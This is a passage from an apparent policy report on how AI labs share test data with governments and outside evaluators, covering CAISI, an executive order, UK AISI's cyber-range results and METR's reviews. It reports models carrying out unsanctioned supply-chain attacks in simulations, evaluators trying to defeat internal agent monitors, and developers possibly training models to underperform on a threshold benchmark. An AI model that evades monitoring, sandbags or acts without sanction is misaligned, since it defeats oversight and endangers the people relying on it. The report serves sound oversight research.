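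But withholding ordinary test results protects a company less than it may seem, because a plaintiff's lawyers can usually demand the originals. A company that never ran the tests may still be liable for failing to discover what a careful developer would have found, and one that warned its users has a better defence than one that didn't. Lawmakers could limit how courts use shared findings. US law bars lawyers from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in damages suits, though they can use the underlying facts. A similar rule for evaluators' reports would remove one reason for companies to keep evaluators out, and injured people could still sue.

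### A government that is also a customer

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how badly a laboratory's relations with a government can go. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 on 25 September 2026, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026).

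The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In August, by contrast, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. As of mid-November, the appeals ruling stood.

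A company in this position might hesitate to give any part of the government a detailed account of how it trains a model to refuse requests. The account would help a safety tester, but it would also document the influence that the Pentagon objected to. Test results showing that an unreleased model was exceptionally good at hacking could also lead officials to demand it for military use or try to delay its sale. CAISI does not answer to the Pentagon, but a company can't be sure that information given to one department will stay there.

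The dispute is weak evidence that sharing test data is dangerous, because it began over contract terms and neither account of it describes the Pentagon using data that Anthropic had given to safety testers. Refusing to share could also make officials more suspicious. A better remedy would be a law limiting what agencies may do with the data. Such a law forbids the US Census Bureau to use people's answers for anything except statistics. But Congress suspended that protection during the Second World War, and the bureau gave other agencies information about Japanese Americans. A legal limit would make sharing safer for a laboratory, but a later government could remove it.

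### Staff time and delay

Even a willing laboratory has to find people to answer questions. Cotra writes that when the four companies answered METR's questionnaire for the pilot study, METR's contacts passed the answers up through the company, lawyers and communications staff reviewed them, and METR received "a Very Official Response". For months after that, while the companies decided on redactions, only a small group within METR could see and discuss all the information. METR also had to explain in advance how each question related to risk, so it couldn't ask a company to describe its training process in detail and then follow up on anything surprising.

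The delay makes the findings less useful. The study covered the period up to 16 March 2026, and METR published it on 19 May. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, the best models' horizon grew by about half in those nine weeks. Letting METR's staff search the company's records and question its researchers as they work would save some of this time, though the company would still want to review what they publish.

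Testing can also delay a release. If a laboratory replaces its best model every ten weeks and waits four weeks for outside testers, the model loses 40% of its time as the laboratory's newest product. The laboratory can shorten this wait by letting testers begin when its staff start using the model. Six weeks of internal use, which Claude Mythos Preview had, would be long enough for the minimum of 20 business days that Charnock and colleagues propose. The testers might have to repeat some work if the model changed during that time.

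Outside evaluators also have limited time. The statement that Haggstrom quotes describes METR, other independent organisations and the laboratories' own safety teams as "woefully under-resourced" for the scale and pace of AI development. Money may no longer be METR's main constraint, since it announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Between March and November 2026, its updates page listed a total of eight reviews, evaluations and attempts to defeat monitoring systems, six at Anthropic and two at OpenAI. If every laboratory offered the same access tomorrow, METR could not use all of it, so a regulator that required more disclosure would also need to pay for people to read what was disclosed.

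### When disclosure rewards not looking

*What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?*, published in June 2025, gives METR's views on what information would help outsiders see those risks. A duty to share such information could reward companies that don't test for risks. Publishing a bad result invites criticism, lawsuits and perhaps regulation, while a company that never runs the test has nothing to publish and may look safer than one that tested carefully.

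The cost of disclosing a problem could deter a company from testing for it. Suppose a test costs $1 million and has a 20% chance of finding a serious problem. Finding the problem early is worth $10 million to the company, but disclosing it costs $8 million in lost sales and legal fees. The expected benefit of testing is 0.2 × ($10 million − $8 million), or $400,000, which is less than the test costs. If the company could report the problem in confidence at a cost of only $2 million, the expected benefit would be $1.6 million and the test would be worth running.

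The criticism of Anthropic's figures on test awareness is a mild example. It was fair, but critics could not have quoted such figures against a developer that had never measured test awareness.

One remedy is to send different information to different recipients. The public might get overall conclusions and scores, while a regulator or trusted evaluator gets the sensitive details. This makes reporting a bad result less damaging to the laboratory without hiding the result from everyone. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025), METR accepted that transparency sometimes conflicts with security and did not ask laboratories to share everything about their models.

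Confidential reporting has two weaknesses. It reduces the public pressure that might make a laboratory fix a problem, so it depends on the recipient's willingness to act. And if the recipient can block a release, the laboratory may still prefer not to look for problems. Requiring laboratories to run certain tests, or at least to publish a list of those they ran and those they skipped, would address this more directly. Readers could then tell whether a test had found no problem or had not been run.

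### Who needs to be kept out

The table applies these arguments to the main kinds of data. The judgments about regulators assume that the regulator can keep secrets and has staff who understand the material, and they would be less favourable to sharing if either assumption were false.

| Data | Main barriers | Secrecy from the public | Secrecy from rivals | Secrecy from a regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
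| Training methods, efficiency gains and research bottlenecks | Competition, trade secrets | Justified | Justified | Not justified, though inspection on the company's premises may be safer than copies |
| Computing power used in training | Competition | Justified for exact figures, less so for rough totals | Justified for exact figures | Not justified |
| Scores and planned release dates of unreleased models | Competition, antitrust, politics | Justified for a limited time | Justified for a limited time; antitrust risk is greatest for release plans | Not justified, if the law limits how other agencies use them |
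| Log-probabilities and activations | Security | Justified for large-scale access | Justified | Not justified for supervised tests |
| Helpful-only versions | Security, misuse | Justified | Justified | Not justified for supervised tests; the regulator needs no copy of the weights |
| Overall scores on dangerous capabilities | Lawsuits, incentives | Rarely justified | Rarely justified | Not justified |
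| Transcripts of biology and hacking tests | Misuse, lawsuits | Justified; often temporary for hacking | Mostly justified, except for warnings about shared weaknesses | Not justified, if specialists handle them securely |
| Weaknesses in safeguards | Misuse, lawsuits | Justified until fixed | Not justified where rivals have the same weakness | Not justified |
| Incident records | Lawsuits, incentives, staff time | Justified for customers' data and attack details, not for the fact that an incident happened | Same as for the public, apart from warnings | Not justified |

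## Government testing before release in the United States and Britain

The main government testers, CAISI in the United States and UK AISI in Britain, can receive data in confidence, but only from companies that choose to cooperate. In June 2026 President Trump also gave a leading role to the National Security Agency (NSA), the part of the Pentagon that intercepts foreign communications and helps protect government networks.

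### What companies hand to CAISI

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which it had renegotiated to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the new agreements allow government staff to evaluate models before public release, assess them again afterwards and do related research. CAISI is also the industry's main point of contact in government for testing, so companies should not have to negotiate separately with each interested department.

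Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. NIST does not report how many evaluations used these versions, so outsiders can't tell how often refusals could have lowered the scores.

The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, where specialists can ask questions that contain secret facts. For example, the most revealing question for testing whether a model could help design a nuclear bomb may contain such facts, so a weapons specialist can't type it into an ordinary commercial interface. However, company engineers without security clearances may learn only that their model did worryingly well, and not on which tasks. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes.

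CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, including some of state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased. That is about two a month if the count starts with the first agreements in August 2024. The total includes evaluations of models already on the market, so it is not the number of models tested before release.

NIST mentions information-sharing in general terms but does not mention training records, computing-power figures or logs of internal use. CAISI therefore seems more like a tester with very good access to the model than like METR during its eleven weeks at Anthropic.

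### The pause on public reports

About a month after CAISI announced the agreements, administration officials reportedly directed it to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out a new executive order. The Wall Street Journal reported the directive on 9 June, citing unnamed sources, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

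Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected. In a letter of 30 June, he asked two White House officials, the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser, to let CAISI publish its research (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He had understood the instruction as an order to "cease" publication, which is stronger than a pause. Even a pause could last a long time, because carrying out an executive order has no obvious end date.

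Budd's case was mainly about competition. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) credits CAISI with publicly showing how the leading Chinese models compare with American ones, and with publishing research on their security vulnerabilities. This is a good argument against a blanket pause in particular, because many Chinese models are free for anyone to download, so a report on one of them needn't reveal an American company's secrets or the existence of an unreleased product.

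Testing continued during the pause, and officials could still act on what they learned, but forecasters and researchers cannot use results they never see. The pause also made a company's statement that CAISI has tested its model less useful to customers. Unless CAISI publishes its findings, customers learn only that a test took place and cannot check whether the results were reassuring.

### Executive Order 14409

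President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Most of the order deals with defending computer systems against attackers who use AI, but Section 3 concerns the release of new models. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to work with other agencies on a secret test of models' hacking ability and a voluntary procedure for companies whose models do well on it.

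Suppose a laboratory finishes training a model on 1 March and decides to take part. Under the order, the procedure would run roughly as follows:

1. On 10 March the laboratory asks the government whether the model is a "covered frontier model".
2. The government runs its classified benchmark, which measures advanced cyber capabilities. The Director of the NSA decides whether the model has reached the threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the Pentagon.
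3. If the model is covered, the laboratory gives the government access, say from 20 March. It can do so for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to anyone else.
4. On 19 April the first "trusted partners" get the model. The laboratory and the government have chosen them together, with the aims of promoting secure innovation and protecting critical infrastructure such as power grids and banks.
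5. The public gets the model later, on a date the laboratory chooses.

The 30 days are a maximum, and they end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. Thirty calendar days contain 20 to 22 business days, excluding holidays, so a laboratory that allowed the full period would just meet the 20-day minimum that Charnock and colleagues propose. A laboratory that allowed four days would also comply with the order. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls the period a 30-day window, which could suggest that testers always get the full 30 days.

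The order sets no deadline for the decision in step 2. If the NSA took three weeks to decide, the 30 days would not begin until then, and a laboratory that wanted to cooperate might have to delay its release. The order also has no instructions for what happens if the government objects to what it finds. It explicitly creates no licensing or preclearance requirement, so it would not stop a laboratory from releasing a model as planned, even if the NSA had told the laboratory that the model was the most dangerous it had ever tested.

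Coverage depends only on hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at breaking into networks would fall outside the scheme. Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5.1 as having crossed the company's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, but that judgment would not have made the model "covered". Government testing for chemical and biological risks still depends on the CAISI agreements. The order doesn't name CAISI. It gives the Commerce Department and NIST, to which CAISI belongs, a consulting role in designing the scheme, but doesn't include them among the officials the NSA director must consult about a particular model. The omission is odd because CAISI has done 40 evaluations, though the director may still consult it.

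Early access has a purpose besides testing. The order directs officials to help agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, including rural hospitals and community banks, get cybersecurity tools and, where appropriate, covered models. A hospital that gets a model with strong hacking abilities a few weeks before criminals do can use it to find and fix security flaws in its own systems. On this view, the government and its trusted partners get the model early mainly to use it rather than to test it.

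Laboratories also have reason to care what else the government may do with a model during those weeks. An agency that breaks into foreign networks would have obvious uses for a model that is good at hacking. The order requires "appropriate" rules on use, confidentiality, insider risk and intellectual property, but leaves their content to the voluntary framework. It also creates no rights enforceable in court against the United States, so a laboratory whose secrets leaked would have to rely on a separate agreement or on trade-secret law.

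### A framework for participants only

On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the framework by the deadline, but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would begin using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reports that officials went over it the next day with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Staff from the chip maker Nvidia also attended. The White House did not plan to publish the framework and would show the details only to participating companies, according to three people familiar with the discussions cited in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

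This is self-defeating for a voluntary scheme, because companies outside the meeting have to decide whether to take part without being able to read what they would be agreeing to. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports that people in the industry have this worry, and that officials planned to promote the framework at a public event later in August. The problem is worst for smaller developers. OpenAI and Anthropic can get a briefing, but a start-up whose model proves unexpectedly good at hacking may not know whom to contact.

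The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It remained unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote that outsiders did not know which models it covered, who could read it, or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with other governments. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, has tried to get a copy through a freedom of information request. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* quotes his argument that final agency decisions like this one are "textbook public records". The exemption for companies' confidential information protects training records well, but it would be a poor fit for rules the government wrote itself. Officials might have a stronger case under an exemption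 for classified material or internal advice.

There are some signs that the programme is in use. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in late August the NSA's deputy director discussed the agency's key role in the programme but did not name the companies taking part. This suggests that at least some companies were taking part, but it does not show which models the NSA had tested, whether any had counted as covered, or whether a test had changed anybody's plans.

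### How voluntary it is

OpenAI dealt with government vetting before the framework existed. In June the White House asked it to limit the release of its next model to users the government had approved, Semafor reported. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that on 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of entities the federal government had vetted. This closely resembles the trusted-partner step in the order, and it happened more than a month before the agencies finished the rules for that step.

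The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework is "voluntary" in name only. The GPT-5.6 episode is decent evidence for this, as is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which showed every laboratory that the government can punish a company in ways other than refusing it a licence. But the system seems less orderly than "licensing" suggests. A company that applies for a licence knows what it has to prove, can usually appeal, and can point to its licence afterwards. The American system gives laboratories none of these advantages, and the public cannot tell whether a laboratory's choices are free or forced.

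Pressure on companies might improve the tests, because a purely voluntary system can miss those with the most to hide. But informal pressure depends on who is on good terms with whom. Two laboratories with equally dangerous models could get different treatment, and nobody outside could compare the cases.

### What Britain's institute gets and publishes

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also relies on companies' consent. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from it before release, which the company could not have done if the institute had the power to demand access. When a company cooperates, the institute can get considerable access. As a trusted testing partner, it can have the developer's cyber classifiers switched off, which it says it does to measure what a model can do under conditions like those of a capable human attacker. In July 2026, one of these tests affected a real software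 project outside the institute.

Britain's institute differs most from the American bodies in what it tells the public. In the autumn of 2026 the AI Security Institute published an incident report, an account of the security changes it had made to its evaluations and the work remaining, and a free software tool for determining when an evaluation has run long enough. On 28 September it reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, carried out unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain more often than the company's earlier models had. A supply-chain attack corrupts software that other programs rely on, and so reaches everyone who installs those programs.

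| | CAISI | NSA under the executive order | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why companies take part | Agreements with five companies | Voluntary framework, with reported pressure | Voluntary cooperation |
| What it tests for | National security risks, including in classified settings | Advanced cyber capabilities | A broad range, including hacking and unsanctioned behaviour |
| What it receives | Models, often with safeguards reduced or removed | Covered models for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them | Models, with filters off where the developer agrees |
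| What the public sees | Reports until June 2026, when officials reportedly told it to pause | No benchmark and, as of 13 October, no framework | Many results, methods and incident reports |

### The Zero Energy test

The AI Security Institute's best-known recent result concerns a *cyber range*, a simulated computer network that testers build to be attacked. The institute's earlier range, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company network. The institute says the attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack.

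Experts had arranged the weaknesses in The Last Ones into a chain, so a solution was certain to exist. After April the institute built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, the British agency that advises organisations on defending their networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no planted way in. A model attacking it has to find flaws its designers did not know about, which is much closer to a real intrusion.

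The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run without human help. Both did original security research along the way. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. The median cost of a run with GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model made 12 runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing.

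Twelve successes out of twelve is a small sample but an informative one. If the model's true success rate were p, the chance of twelve successes in a row would be p^12. That falls to 5% when

p = 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.78

so the institute could be 95% confident that the model succeeds on this network at least 78% of the time, provided the runs were independent. The cost is at least as striking. At $100 an hour, an illustrative rate, an expert's 20 hours on the much easier network would cost $2,000. For the same money, an attacker could run GPT-6.2 Astra against the harder one about twelve times.

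Several conditions made the attack easier than a real one. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than the designers had intended. The mistake mainly made the start of the attack easier, and getting a first foothold is often a large part of an intruder's work. A real security team might notice an intruder at any point in a five-hour attack and shut it out. The safeguards matter most for an ordinary customer. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol did, so a criminal using an ordinary subscription should not expect to match the institute's results.

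The main finding, about the change since April, still holds. The Last Ones also had no active defenders, and within eight months models went from first solving it to reliably beating a network with better security and no planted route. The institute considers the result consistent with OpenAI's own rating of both models as "Critical" for cyber risk. It can't yet compare companies because it has reported Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, but it expects to test others later. The strongest models have already reached Zero Energy's ceiling, so only the speed and cost of a run can still distinguish them.

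Whether the tests came before release is less certain. OpenAI published its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra in September and released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so the public learned the results only after both models were out. The institute may have run some or all of the tests earlier and shared the findings privately with OpenAI. The result is good evidence of what the models can do, but not that government testing influenced their release, because the publication date does not show when the tests were run.

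Britain can still use a late result to warn people. After publication, the National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to reassess their resilience immediately, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Such a warning would be more useful a month before release, when organisations would have time to act before attackers had the model. But a public warning then would also disclose an unreleased product, and the laboratory might be less willing to share its next one.

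### Washington asks companies to keep models from Britain

For part of the autumn, it was unclear whether the UK AI Security Institute would get early access to new American models. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story in the Deccan Chronicle, reported on 25 September 2026 that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared new models with partners. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, gives a blunter reason, "Because they're American companies". The White House asked for an American review first, not a permanent ban on British testing.

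By then Anthropic had twice declined to submit a model to the institute within a month (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). It isn't clear that the White House was behind both refusals, since the first, which concerned Mythos 5.1, came several weeks before news of the request came out.

The security argument has some merit. If a new model can find unknown flaws in American government systems, each extra organisation that has it adds some risk, and a few weeks' head start would give defenders time to patch them. UK AISI had also just had a serious incident. But Britain is among America's closest intelligence partners, and the National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart. A model also finds the same flaws in British hospitals as in American ones, so if the aim is to let defenders go first, British defenders have a claim to early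 access too.

Testing in sequence would also take more time than companies have. If the Americans used their full 30 days and the British then took the 20 business days (four weeks) that Charnock and colleagues recommend, the two reviews would take 58 days. Anthropic's last two releases were 70 days apart. A company on that schedule would probably cut the British test short or run it after release, even without being told to. If both governments tested at the same time, the reviews would take 30 days.

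Delaying UK AISI's access would have harmed the public more than the British government, because it would also have delayed published findings about the newest American models. UK AISI was the main government source of such findings, since CAISI was reportedly under instructions not to publish and the NSA's benchmark was classified.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, and that American developers could again give the institute early access without getting into trouble with the White House. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which relays the story, presents the reversal as a softer stance on international safety efforts. A month later, Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 included a section on the institute's testing. British access still depended, as before, on a company's goodwill and on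 Washington not objecting. The executive order does not settle whether a foreign government can be a trusted partner, and the British government did not respond when Axios asked about this in August.

### The case for secrecy and the NSA's two roles

There are legitimate national-security reasons to classify the American benchmark. Its tasks may rely on software flaws that the NSA knows about and the software's makers do not, in which case publishing them would help attackers exploit those flaws. A developer that knew the tasks could train a model on them to inflate its score, or train it to do badly on them to stay below the threshold. Foreign spies could also use a public ranking of the most dangerous unreleased models to choose which company to target first.

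These reasons apply to the questions, the threshold and some of the scores. They hardly apply to the programme's rules, such as how a company enters it, how long a decision takes, and what the government may do with a model. A critic quoted in The Daily Signal makes the same distinction, accepting that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but sees "no good reason to hide how the program works". Zero Energy suggests that even test results can be less secret than the NSA's. The British institute published a range's general design, the success rate and the cost. This was easier for the British because they built a network for the purpose and did not need to use a spy agency's stock of secret flaws.

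Secrecy makes it more important for someone to check the testers' work. Under the executive order, the NSA helps to develop the benchmark and set the threshold, and its director decides which models have reached it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to this concentration of authority because nobody outside has both the expertise and the access to catch a mistake. Mistakes are fairly likely; Anthropic, for example, plans to drop its own DNA-screening test because the automatic grader may be unreliable. If the NSA's grader had a similar fault, a dangerous model could go undesignated or a harmless one could be held in review for a month, and the developer would have no way to find the error.

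The Federation proposes that the Pentagon appoint independent assessors from among the *federally funded research and development centres*, which do research for the government but are run by universities or nonprofits. It names four candidates, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. They already have secure buildings, staff who know the field, and contracts with the agencies involved. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the companies whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The proposal follows the example of FedRAMP, a programme in which outside assessors examine the security of cloud services and government officials decide whether to authorise them.

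This would make the assessors independent of the laboratories. METR can't claim to be fully independent, because it uses companies' models for free. The assessors would still not be very independent of the NSA, because the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, would appoint them and pays for much of their other work. An assessor who found the agency's benchmark badly flawed would be criticising part of an important client. CAISI could provide a second check from a different department, and it has more experience of testing frontier models than most of the proposed centres are likely to have. However, it answers to the same president and has reportedly already had to stop publishing.

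The Federation accepts that an extra assessor would take time and money but considers this manageable. Time is the harder part if the assessor has to examine every model within 30 days or less. Examining the benchmark itself once or twice a year for faulty grading and tasks that have become too easy could provide much of the benefit without delaying any release.

The Federation also wants NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, to publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. A bank that gets early access to a covered model, weeks before its competitors, can repair its systems while theirs remain exposed. At present, an applicant that the government turns down can't know what it lacked. Publishing the criteria would pose very little security risk, because a list of what a bank or power company must do to qualify would reveal nothing about the benchmark.

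## Outside evaluators and researchers admitted by the laboratories

Laboratories also admit evaluators and researchers from outside government. Their offers range from $1,000 of free model use to a desk in the company's office. The arrangements differ in who chooses the question, who pays, what the outsiders see and who controls what they publish.

### Programmes for academic researchers

OpenAI's Researcher Access Program has offered academics up to $1,000 in credits for using its models, and Anthropic has a similar programme for work on AI safety. The researcher proposes a question, and the company decides whether to support it. The researcher can normally publish without asking the company's permission, but usually gets only black-box access to models already on sale.

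The credits cover little research on agents. GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks on the Zero Energy network had a median cost of $168 per run, so $1,000 would pay for five runs.

### Legal protection for good-faith testing

Many academics test models without joining a programme, and some of those tests break the company's terms of service, which typically forbid attempts to get round safeguards. The company can close the researcher's account. In the United States it could also try to sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking.

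The Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. This helps a researcher checking whether other users' conversations can be stolen. It may not help one testing whether a chatbot gives women worse medical advice, because bad advice is not a security flaw. The policy also doesn't stop companies from suing. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI research from the ban on breaking digital locks. It reasoned that researchers' main obstacles, such as closed accounts, came from the companies' control of their own services rather than from the ban.

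In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed two kinds of "safe harbour" for outside researchers. In the legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue researchers who follow set rules for disclosing flaws. The technical safe harbour protects researchers' accounts, for example by letting universities vet researchers or by giving suspended users an independent appeal. The technical protection probably matters more from day to day, because lawsuits are unlikely and a suspension ends a project immediately.

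*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) added three proposals from software security: a standard form for reporting flaws, a disclosure programme with legal protection at each company, and a shared body to pass reports to every developer affected. If a student today finds a string of characters that makes three companies' models explain how to make a nerve agent, the student might email one company and get no reply. Under the proposal, a single report with the exact prompt, the model versions and the success rate would reach all three.

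Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* describes a workshop where experts also called for legal protection, as well as standardised evaluation practices and clearer terminology. A company might worry that criminals would claim to be researchers, but it could exclude most of them by requiring people to report flaws privately and do nothing harmful with what they obtain. Safe harbours are easy for a laboratory to offer, but they reveal nothing new about unreleased models or training, because a protected researcher still sees only what a customer sees.

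### Reviews of a company's own argument

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the leading developers' industry body, describes outside assessments mainly as a way to confirm a company's evaluations and safety claims. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports fit that description. Anthropic writes the argument, so it largely chooses the question that METR examines. METR reads a fuller version of the report than the public gets, asks for more evidence and publishes its opinion. It is not paid for the reviews.

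The first of these reviews came out in October 2025. METR read redacted and unredacted drafts and obtained further evidence in writing and in conversation. Both Anthropic's report and METR's review were revised several times as a result, which presumably improved the report but also made it harder for the public to see what had been wrong with it.

METR had a partial remedy by March 2026, when it published two reviews of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) reviewed the version dated 11 February and a version it received on 3 March, and included an appendix on the differences between the two reviews. It did the same for the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, and recommends reading the original review, which covers the report as Anthropic first wrote it.

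In that section Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models posed a very low risk of causing catastrophe by automating research. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this. Much of its criticism concerned the small, coarse staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. With only 15 people surveyed, one answer is 7% of the total. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could fully automate it. It recommended a bigger survey with finer answer options, and other evidence that would give earlier warning.

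METR nevertheless accepted the conclusion. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone, but it also had its own test results, and nobody had publicly reported Opus 4.6 automating any key field of research. The lack of reports is useful evidence because thousands of customers had access to the model and could have noticed such an ability. METR could infer very little from a lack of reports about a model that Anthropic kept for its own staff.

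METR also used evidence from its previous review. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, this included five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of the earlier report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. A reviewer with this material can find a gap in an argument, as METR did. Finding a relevant fact that the company never mentioned is much harder, because the reviewer has to think to ask about it.

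### One question put to four companies

METR chose the question for its *Frontier Risk Report*, which examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a rogue deployment. The assessment covered each company from 16 February to 16 March 2026, a fixed period not tied to any model release. METR designed it to be repeatable and tentatively planned another for late 2026.

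Each company approved the non-public facts about itself that METR could disclose, but none could approve or reject the public report as a whole. Some earlier agreements had required METR to submit its reports for approval. This time it sent the companies a near-final draft a week before publication, only as notice, and made minor edits in response to their comments.

METR discloses the concessions it made. Any company could withdraw without public notice until it had approved its non-public information for the report. Companies could remove or anonymise facts about themselves, and METR mentioned this only when it judged the missing facts highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and it left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

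The right to leave quietly is the biggest problem for a reader. A company that expected a bad result could have withdrawn, and the published report would have looked like a complete study of the others. Outsiders cannot rule out that a fifth company did this. METR offered the option to get companies to take part in something new, which was probably a reasonable concession for a pilot. In a regular assessment, METR could publish the list of participants at the start so that a withdrawal would at least be visible.

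### Evaluators inside Anthropic

An *embedded evaluator* works inside the laboratory with access similar to an employee's, which avoids some of the delay of questionnaires and negotiated disclosures. METR tried this on a small scale earlier in 2026, when one of its staff members spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents.

In September, Amodei called on every frontier company to give a team of embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and committed Anthropic to doing so whether or not others followed. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to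 work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a six-person METR team this access. Anthropic supplies the team's equipment and workspace. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report, compares the team's access to internal tools and systems with that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team.

METR publishes its findings and Anthropic cannot veto them, as Boero (2026) also reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. But Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive material, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A right to redact is weaker than a veto, but the difference can become small. In November, METR could publish its conclusion about Anthropic's pace but not most of its best evidence, although it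 could tell readers how much the redactions mattered.

Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. In October it was in early talks with Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter, as well as access. Anthropic's requirements for evaluators include expertise and independence, and it says they should not own shares in the company they evaluate.

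Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) puts Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, in charge of testing models and their safeguards and assessing alignment. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years, a combined average of at least $400 million a year. By comparison, METR raised roughly $71 million in commitments in six months.

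Accenture can therefore hire far more people than METR, but it is less independent financially. Anthropic is paying it, and *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Anthropic said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also earns money by helping other businesses use AI, including Claude, so a report that frightened Claude's customers could lose it both evaluation work from Anthropic and consulting work from those customers. Tech Policy Press published a proposal for frontier companies to pay into a common assessment fund, with the Frontier Model Forum bringing together the first members. An evaluator's income would then no longer depend on one client, but the companies could still collectively favor gentle evaluators unless somebody else chose who received the money.

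### What OpenAI and Google offer

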